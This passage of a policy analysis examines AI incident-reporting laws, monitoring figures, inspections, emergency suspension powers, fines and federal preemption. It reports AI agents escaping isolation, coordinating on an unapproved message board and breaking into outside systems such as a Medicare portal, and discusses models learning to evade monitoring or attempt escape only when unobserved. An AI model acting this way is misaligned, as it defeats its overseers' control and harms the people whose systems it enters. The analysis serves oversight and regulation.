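The public therefore heard about the Hugging Face incident first from the victim, and five days later from the company responsible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, criticizes this order and says a working reporting system would have reversed it.

### What counts as an incident

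Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
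- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. The agents escaped their isolation and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. But escaping from a developer is not quite the same as deceiving it, and the meaning of "materially" is also open to dispute.

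Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI finds it "far from clear" whether the attack was a "critical safety incident", the term used in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Snow's interpretation matters more for now because Cal OES receives the reports.

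The legislature partly chose this result through late amendments, which narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). This keeps out trivial reports, but officials hear about a loss of control only after somebody has been injured. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

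The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and unauthorised access to weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, which would clearly include the Hugging Face agents. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer could reply that it never lost control because it could have switched the agents off at any time. The Canary Institute is asking the sponsors to settle this in the text.

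The EU has a different problem, which is that its AI Act and Code of Practice don't cover the same incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. A company could argue that a break-in with no such result falls outside the Act, so OpenAI might understandably have doubted that it had to report the RubyGems incident in May.

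The FRONTIER Act's sponsors added near misses in their November revision. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of a later safeguard or luck. It would be hard to write a sensible definition that excluded the Hugging Face incident or the Medicare break-in.

Critics of broad definitions of an incident worry that developers will report everything to protect themselves. AI agents often get around minor restrictions, and a regulator with a few dozen staff can't investigate each case. A law could require an urgent report only if an agent reaches a system outside the company or disables a safeguard. Developers would report everything less serious in a monthly list, which officials could check for patterns.

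*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a developer required to report every escape can reduce the number of reports by training its models not to attempt escape, or can accidentally train them to attempt it only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress to a regulator who only counts reports, so a fall in reported incidents is reassuring only if someone also checks how well the monitoring works.

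### When the clock starts

The table shows when OpenAI's first report would have been due if each set of rules had covered the two break-ins. The Hugging Face deadlines run from 21 July, the latest date by which OpenAI must have known. The Medicare deadlines run from 30 June, on the generous assumption that the break-in happened on the last day of the month and OpenAI noticed it immediately.

| Rules | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Hugging Face | Medicare |
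|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | A new under secretary at the Department of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | 24 July | 3 July |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New York State | 24 July | 3 July |
| EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The EU's AI Office | 26 July | 5 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Cal OES | 5 August | 15 July |

SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with the shortest period for disruption of critical infrastructure. The New York and Illinois laws couldn't have applied to either break-in, because they take effect in January 2027.

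In the Hugging Face case, the deadlines would hardly have mattered, because OpenAI went public well before California's would have expired. The law's weakness there was its definition. In the Medicare case, the delay was the main problem, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI would have missed a deadline, because SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. If OpenAI discovered the break-in at the end of June, a report in early September would have been about seven weeks late even under the longest deadline in the table, but it would have been on time if the discovery came at the end of August.

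A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. If monitoring software flags a suspicious session in June but no engineer reads the alert until September, the company can say that it discovered the incident in September. The statute doesn't specify whether an alert counts as discovery, or whether it matters if the monitoring software is itself an AI model.

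The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, because its 72-hour reporting period could also start when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. The November revision of the FRONTIER Act goes further by covering incidents that a developer should have known about. A court would then have to decide what a careful company would have noticed, and companies would complain, with some justification, that nobody knows how careful they have to be. A simpler rule would count an incident as discovered a fixed period after an automated alert, perhaps seven days, whether or not anyone had read the alert.

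A shorter reporting deadline in California might still not have helped Australia. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. It also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, who usually has the most urgent need to know.

### What happens to the report

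A Californian report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether internal use was involved. Developers may amend the report if they learn more, but don't have to. Cal OES must review what developers send and may review reports from the public. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Only a handful of companies have to report, so a summary specific enough to be informative will also let readers guess the company.

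All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without facing its fine. Even for large developers, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, after late amendments cut it from $10 million. A company that expected an honest report to cost it $100 million in lawsuits might decide to risk the fine.

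The EU's Code goes further by requiring a developer that has signed it to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report can be short because the developer will know little at that stage, but the developer eventually has to explain the cause.

However, a company is not the best judge of its own accident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that in American aviation, one office collects confidential reports and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can demand evidence. The FRONTIER Act's July text would create only an office to collect reports. The United States briefly had something like a crash investigator for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. The board produced a useful report on a break-in at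 Microsoft, but it could not compel evidence and was not established by statute. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

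The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

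AI companies could use something similar. According to The Next Web, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts like OpenAI's within days of the Hugging Face announcement. Several companies had apparently run into the same kind of problem at about the same time, and a warning from the first to notice might have helped the others.

The protection for pilots also suggests an answer to the objection about self-incrimination. In the United States, companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so a reporting duty is probably lawful. But company lawyers will want reports to be as short and bland as possible, because Cal OES can pass them to other agencies and an admission could cost the company money in court. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November. A law could protect companies from government fines for near misses they report promptly, and set heavy fines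 for hiding them. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover deliberate violations or harm that has already happened.

Under this bargain, anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but experts would often recognise an AI company from a description of its model. Protection from fines would therefore have to be the main incentive to report. That protection would also need a limit on how often it covers the same fault, or a company could report the fault every month instead of fixing it.

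### Routine figures about safeguards

Safeguards can weaken without causing any incident. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this might happen at a company that uses AI agents to write its own software. Managers grant exceptions to the access rules, and the exceptions pile up. Engineers remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agents propose more and more changes to the software, but the company doesn't hire more people to review them. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards because they respond to the same pressures. Rasmussen made the same argument about layered defences in factories.

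Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking changes that agents propose. In January the agents propose 150 changes a day, so the reviewers can give each one 24 minutes. By June the agents propose 600, which leaves six minutes each. The statement in the safety plan that a human reviews every change is still true, and an auditor who only compared the plan with the records would find nothing wrong.

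Carlucci and colleagues would have developers regularly report figures such as:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers
- how long it takes from an alert until someone intervenes
- how many changes agents propose compared with what reviewers can handle, with spot checks on the quality of reviews
- how many exceptions to the access rules are in force, and how old they are

Data on the delay between alert and intervention would be especially useful. The researchers found that public descriptions of monitoring mostly involve checks after an agent has finished a session, so a warning may arrive when the change is already in place. An average could hide the delay that matters. If the delay is one minute for 99 alerts and nine hours for the hundredth, the average is about 6.4 minutes, but the nine-hour delay might be the important one. A law should require companies to report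 their longest delays as well as the average.

Publishing all of this would show attackers which activity nobody monitors and how long they have before anyone reacts. The researchers therefore propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see totals or redacted figures, while a designated auditor, such as a government AI institute or a contractor, would get the full data in confidence. For example, a public report might say that the number of exceptions more than 90 days old had risen from 12 to 40. The auditor would also see which systems the exceptions applied to and who had approved them.

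The auditor's copy could leak too. Governments are not reliably better than companies at protecting data, as the Medicare portal shows. It is probably safest for the auditor to examine the most sensitive figures on the company's premises and for the regulator to keep only the conclusions.

The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires on risk from internal use are a weak form of continuing monitoring. A developer can propose a different reasonable schedule, and its summary may give opinions about risk without any figures. The California Office of Emergency Services must allow only staff who need the information to see the summaries.

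A company could game figures like these by turning its old exceptions into permanent permissions. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they haven't confirmed that safeguards are drifting at any real company. Only the companies could check this drift now, which is a reason to start collecting the figures.

### Random inspections

Someone has to check that the figures are true. The best evidence on whether inspections work comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

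The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. Random selection is important because regulators usually inspect workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries at such a workplace would often fall the next year even without an inspection, because the bad year was unusual, and the inspector would wrongly get credit for the drop.

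These results are encouraging for inspections that check definite rules, such as whether a machine has a guard. They are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Since there are too few frontier developers to choose between at random, a regulator could inspect all of them and choose the dates and records at random. Under the draft clause on internal use, for example, an inspector could arrive unannounced, pick 20 model versions that staff had used in the past year, and ask to see the approval for each.

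If a tenth of the versions lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If only one in a hundred lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 18%. Random inspections are therefore good at finding frequent lapses but likely to miss a single secret project, which a regulator would do better to rely on an employee to report.

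SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections. The July FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary no power to demand documents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, although the private verifiers could see records at any time. These contractors would have the best access to information inside the company, so the officials receiving its incident reports would depend on them to check those reports.

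### Employees who speak up

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, as Illinois also requires. Officers receive quarterly summaries of complaints, except those that accuse them.

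The rules on evidence favour the employee. A dismissed employee has to show only that speaking up probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can grant relief before the case ends, so the employee need not wait years for it.

The protection is much narrower than it looks. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors. An OpenAI engineer who learned of the Medicare break-in in June and wanted to tell somebody wouldn't be covered by this part of the law unless safety was part of the job. Even a safety engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company was breaking SB 53, and a company doesn't break SB 53 by keeping quiet about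 an incident it has no duty to report. The Australian government also isn't on the list of people the engineer could tell. California's general whistleblower law might have protected the engineer, since breaking into a government computer is usually a crime, but few employees would want to risk their career on uncertain protection.

A narrow definition of an incident therefore keeps information from the regulator in two ways, because the company has no duty to report events outside the definition and staff who report them have less protection. The July FRONTIER Act would let members of the public send confidential reports to the under secretary, so an employee could use that route. But *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing in the bill would protect the employee's job. An earlier draft covered the whole industry, and its wording would be easy to restore.

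### Reports that nobody acts on

In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system* reports that, according to crash investigators, the FAA had failed to act on data showing more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and airliners there in the previous three years, or about 14 a day. Aviation has one of the best reporting systems of any industry, and the FAA already had the information it needed.

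An AI regulator could fail in the same way with far fewer reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July FRONTIER Act provides no money for the under secretary's office and doesn't require anyone to act on an incident report. The bill would also override the states' reporting rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the private audit market would take years to set up. California might then stop receiving reports before federal officials were ready to read them.

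Congress could keep the state rules in force until the federal office had staff and a working system for receiving reports. It could also set deadlines for the office. For instance, an official might have to reply to every urgent report within three days, saying whether the office would investigate, warn other companies or take no action, and why. An overworked official could still choose "no action" every time, but Congress would have a written decision to examine after an accident.

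## The regulator and its powers to correct, stop and punish

Suppose an official answers an urgent report and finds that a company's agents still have internet access they should have lost a month ago. The official needs a way to make the company remove that access. Regulators usually begin with advice, which takes little effort and often works, and keep stronger powers for companies that ignore it. Companies will know that a regulator whose only real power is to shut down a model will seldom use that power.

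### From advice to suspension

The table shows how officials could put pressure on a developer under the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act.

| Step | What it takes | Who decides | How fast | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A verifier finds a weakness and recommends a correction | The verifier | The developer replies within 14 days | No need, because the advice isn't binding |
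| Corrective order | Rules, still to be written, on when correction is compulsory | Probably the under secretary | Unknown; the rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law | Probably in the ordinary federal courts |
| Fine | Proof that the developer broke a duty in the bill | A court, after the federal or a participating state's attorney general sues | Months or years | Appeal to a higher court |
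| Court order to comply | The same proof | A court | Days if urgent, otherwise months | Appeal to a higher court |
| Provisional suspension | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Immediately | A hearing inside the department |
| Final suspension | A written finding with facts and reasons | The Secretary of Commerce | After the hearing, or after ten days if nobody asks for one | The federal district court in Washington |

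The corrective order is the weak step. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million a day for breaking its own safety plan, and can fine a very large one the same amount for refusing to hire a verifier or show it records. But if a company follows its plan and the verifier still finds its safeguards inadequate, the bill sets no fine. The company could meet its duty to reply by writing that it intends to do nothing. Unless the under secretary's rules provided an intermediate step, officials would have to wait until they could call the danger an imminent catastrophe before acting. The title of *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes this gap well.

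A corrective order can be modest. For the agents with internet access, it might give the company ten days to cut off that access, require a second team to confirm this, and fine the company $1 million for each day after the deadline. Evidence such as the company's own access logs could be enough, because a mistaken order would cause only a few days' inconvenience. Officials should need much stronger evidence to stop a model that millions of people use, unless the harm would occur before they could collect that evidence.

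### The Great American AI Act becomes the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in early June 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as turning the leading state laws into nationwide standards, with fines and injunctions for companies that don't comply. The Commerce Department would also set minimum standards of quality. The draft would have established in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the department, under a director appointed by the Secretary. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

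Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, they had first collected comments, narrowed the preemption of state law and sharpened the rules on audits and reports. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

However, the July bill dropped most of the draft's provisions for the people who would run the system. A single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints. The bill gives the official no budget and no special power to hire, and doesn't mention CAISI. Developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the official would have to write minimum requirements for safety plans, write the rules for licensing verifiers, define which changes to a model count as substantial,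 and open a confidential channel for incident reports. Any time spent hiring staff would come out of those 180 days.

The Hugging Face attack became public in the week before the bill was introduced and led to further demands on the bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add requirements on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately.

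Trahan's November revisions would create an Office of AI Security that could order a developer to make specific corrections. This is probably the most useful change to the bill so far, because it adds the missing step between advice and suspension. The new text will need to specify what evidence the office must have to issue an order, how long a company has to comply, and whether the company must obey while it appeals. Without money or staff, the office would also have trouble working out which correction to order.

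### How an emergency order would work

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce learns that a new model has escaped from its developer's network and is attacking power companies. Under the July bill, the Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, without waiting for a technical assessment. The Secretary would normally have to first warn the company and let it try to fix the problem, but could skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and could stop research and internal use as well as sales.

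The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. If the company asked on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, only five days would remain to issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, so a model could be out of use for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew the suspension.

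A federal court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Until the Secretary issued a final order, however, a court could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a company could lose 45 days of business without a judge considering whether the order was justified. The hearing is a poor substitute for court review, because the Secretary, or an officer chosen by the Secretary, would be judging the Secretary's own decision. Congress would receive both kinds of order within three days, but the public might not learn the reasons for a provisional order, because the bill requires publication only for final orders.

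It makes sense to keep judges out at first, because a company could otherwise persuade one to lift the order while the attack continued. But a law could also prevent this by leaving the order in force and requiring a judge to review it within, say, a week.

Other parts of this section are better. The Secretary can restrict one use of a model, or one group of users, instead of stopping the model completely. An order normally also covers modified versions of the model and new models that the company trains largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't get round the order by adjusting and renaming the model. Each order must state what would end it. If the company applies to have it lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

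### What counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster as large as those in California's definition. The word "present" therefore describes the risk rather than the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon three years from now poses a risk today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend it today.

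A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree. Until that is settled, an aggressive Secretary could use the literal reading against an unpopular company, while a cautious one might wait for evidence that the bill doesn't require.

The bill doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". Nothing requires the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary can avoid the assessment by publishing none. The Secretary must consult the under secretary, who is supposed to have the expertise, but can ignore the advice.

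Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same complaint about the federal and Californian proposals of November. A legislature can easily authorise a shutdown, but officials still need to know what evidence justifies one and who may act on it. A law could list situations that would normally justify a shutdown. One might be that a model has broken into systems outside the company and the company can't show that it has stopped every copy. Another might be that two teams, working separately, have got dangerous help with a weapon from a model on public sale. Officials could check the first within hours and the second within days.

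No list would cover everything, so the law would also need a general clause for unforeseen dangers. Orders under that clause could reasonably expire sooner.

The Hugging Face attack would have been a difficult case even with a good definition. An emergency order has to name a developer and a model, and the Secretary might not have known whom to send it to during the five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

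### Rehearsing the shutdown

An order to stop a model is useful only if the company can carry it out. The company must find every running copy, cancel their passwords and permissions, and deal with any tasks they left unfinished. If it uses the same model to monitor its other agents, it needs a replacement ready, or the shutdown will switch off the monitoring too.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 copies of a model, and its shutdown procedure stops 99.5% of them within ten minutes, leaving 100 still running. Those 100, acting at the speed of the Hugging Face attack, could do a lot of damage before an engineer found them. Rehearsing the shutdown before an emergency would show the company where the remaining copies were and why the procedure missed them.

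The July FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety plan to describe how the developer responds to incidents, but it doesn't require the developer to rehearse a shutdown. An inspector could easily check compliance with a rehearsal requirement by choosing the day and counting what was still running after an hour. A company could protect its customers by first testing the procedure on models that only its own staff use. This test would miss some problems of a public shutdown, such as disruption to a hospital that depends on the model, but it would reveal many others.

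### What a false alarm would cost

The United States has already had something like an emergency shutdown. Rasser wrote in July that two of America's most capable AI models had gone offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), probably describing the same episode, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways past their safeguards. Officials used an export control law because they had no law about dangerous models.

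The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies, but an administration could probably get around it by giving a different reason, such as trade or espionage.

A mistaken suspension could be very expensive. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November, or about $185 million a day. If an order stopped everything the company sold, 18 days would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue, and the full 45 days of a provisional order about $8.3 billion. A real order would usually cost less, because it would cover one or two models and many customers could switch to others. But customers would also have losses, and some use these models to defend their computers against attack.

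The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage. Measured only in money, a complete 45-day stop at a company of this size would therefore do more harm than the smallest disaster that could justify it. That is a strong argument for partial restrictions when the expected damage is near the threshold. A complete stop is easier to justify for the largest risks from AGI. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a 45-day stop was certain to prevent it, the stop would be worth its cost if the probability of the disaster was above about one in 1,200. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely, so disputes over a stop will usually be about the evidence.

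The bill doesn't compensate companies that lose money because of a mistaken order. This prevents officials from being too timid, but it also removes one reason for them to be careful. Paying companies a small part of their losses from an unjustified order might be a fair compromise.

### The SAFE AI Act and California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, the day before Trahan announced the revisions, California published its own recommendations for stronger state law. They were the product of an executive order that Newsom had signed in September, and the state consulted experts including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), contains four main proposals:

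- the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers
- independent organisations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment
- companies would report more incidents and have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

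These powers are more useful together than alone. Baseline standards would give officials a reason to demand a correction long before an emergency, and a verified shutdown procedure would give them a way to carry out an emergency order. The announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the full report for its detailed guidance on this subject, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Bullock also said the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is stronger than the power to set a cap.

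The recommendations depend on new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on it.

On 19 November, three members of Congress, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety plans, incident reports, fines, and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger is closer than the FRONTIER Act's to what people usually mean by an emergency, because the danger itself must be immediate, not merely the risk. The outline also leaves states free to go further, and Maloy said it would make room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The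 sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so it is too early to judge how quickly an order could take effect or who could appeal it.

### Fines compared with revenue

The table compares the maximum fines in one law and two bills with the daily revenue of two companies. The first has revenue of $185 million a day, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. The second has about $1.37 million a day, or $500 million a year, the level at which the state laws begin to treat a developer as large. The figures for Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill of July 2026 come from his office.

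| Violation | Maximum fine | Share of a day's revenue at Anthropic | Share of a day's revenue at $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.5% | 73% |
| Breaking an ordinary duty in the FRONTIER Act | $1 million a day | 0.5% | 73% |
| Breaking an ordinary duty in Lieu's bill | $2 million a day | 1.1% | 146% |
| Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | $10 million a day | 5.4% | 730% |
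| Defying a shutdown order under Lieu's bill | $20 million a day | 10.8% | 1,460% |

Anthropic would earn enough in about eight minutes to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. The same fine would be a significant expense for a smaller company, so a fixed maximum has the least effect on the developers that probably pose the most risk.

Whether a fine deters a company depends more on what the company gains by breaking the rule than on its total revenue. Suppose testing a model properly would delay its release by two weeks and cost the company $50 million in lost sales. If the company skips the tests, it breaks an ordinary duty for 14 days, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine is $14 million. If it has an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $7 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the tests. Officials could raise the total by counting several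 violations, but they couldn't be sure a court would agree.

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by tying the maximum fine to the company's size, a rule American legislators could copy in one sentence. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company whose revenue in every quarter of the year matched Anthropic's in the third, 3% would be about $2 billion.

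Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. This would probably deter an executive more than the penalty of $10 million a day, because prison is harder to treat as a business expense. But it applies only to emergency orders, so an executive who ignores the ordinary duties would risk only the company's money.

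### Who should hold these powers

An existing department can start sooner than a new agency. Commerce already has CAISI, whose staff know the developers and have tested their models. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would be odd for Congress to strengthen this centre and then give the main regulatory duties to a different office in the same department. But Commerce exists to promote American business, and that role is awkward to combine with shutting down one of American business's most successful products.

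A proposed ballot measure in California took the other approach. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes a new AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members who would need specified expertise. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could investigate companies, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders, and the companies would fund it through registration fees and annual assessments. A commission like this has a single purpose, and because it has several members, one bad appointment does less damage. But seven people may be slow to agree in an emergency. The commission could let the chair issue a 72-hour order and then vote on whether to extend it.

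It is hard to write a regulator's independence from politicians into law. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a single politician, the Secretary of Commerce, would appoint the under secretary and decide on every suspension. Congress has traditionally protected regulators by giving them fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025, so fixed terms may offer little protection. Published reasons and quick court review might work better, because they make it harder for anyone to stop a model, or leave a dangerous one running, as a political favour.

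Expertise may be the hardest requirement to meet. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay good researchers several times as much. If an expert cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the June draft's $100 million would pay for 250 of them. Skilled assessors are already scarce, so the office would have to train many of its own staff or hire them from the organisations it needed as auditors.

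Funding the regulator is an easier problem. Five developers could pay for a $100 million office with $20 million each, less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue. Setting the fee by a fixed formula would stop a company from threatening to withhold its share after an unwelcome decision.

Even with enough money and staff, officials would still lack reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to start a new office with clear duties, such as checking whether companies keep their promises, and to let it order larger corrections as its methods improve. The lack of tests is a weaker reason to withhold emergency powers, because officials don't need a perfect test to recognise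 a model that is already breaking into other companies' computers.

### The argument over preemption

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. In the draft statute whose threshold depends on monthly users, Ball argues that a growing patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce, fragments safety practices and makes it harder for start-ups and open-source projects to compete. Small companies may not be able to afford lawyers in every state, as large ones can. State rules could also conflict in an emergency, for example if one state ordered a company to stop a model that another state depended on for hospital security.

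Opponents reply that states have done most of the regulating so far, and that a weak federal law could leave the public less protected than it is now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes some of the July changes but still objects to displacing state safeguards. Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

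The June draft would have prevented states from regulating AI model development for three years. The July bill covers less but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But a state could argue that a law already in force doesn't impose anything "new", and the courts might need years to decide.

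On a plain reading, the July text would displace only part of California's November plan. Compulsory verification and wider incident reporting fall within the three areas, but the shutdown power, the cap on recursive self-improvement and perhaps the baseline standards fall outside them, so California could probably still adopt those. The clause making the emergency section the only route to a suspension applies only to federal officials.

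A state attorney general who opted in to receive reports could also sue a developer for fines under the federal law, but a later federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. An administration friendly to the industry could file its own case and settle it cheaply, which would probably end the state's case too. Congress could prevent this by letting the states object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

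The SAFE AI Act's approach, a federal minimum that states can exceed, is safer while nobody knows whether a federal office will work, but it gives companies less certainty. Congress could give them more certainty by agreeing to override a state rule once the federal office has enforced an equivalent one for two years. The industry would then have a reason to want the office to succeed.

### California sues OpenAI

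The state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Rather than wait for stronger AI laws, the state relied on general law, which applies to companies whether or not they make AI.

General law has some advantages over a specialised statute. Under general law, it doesn't matter how much computation OpenAI used to train the models, or whether the attack fits the definition of a critical safety incident. Each side in a lawsuit can also usually demand relevant documents from the other, which is more than the July FRONTIER Act would allow the under secretary to do. That bill would leave general laws alone, so states could still bring cases like this one after it passed.

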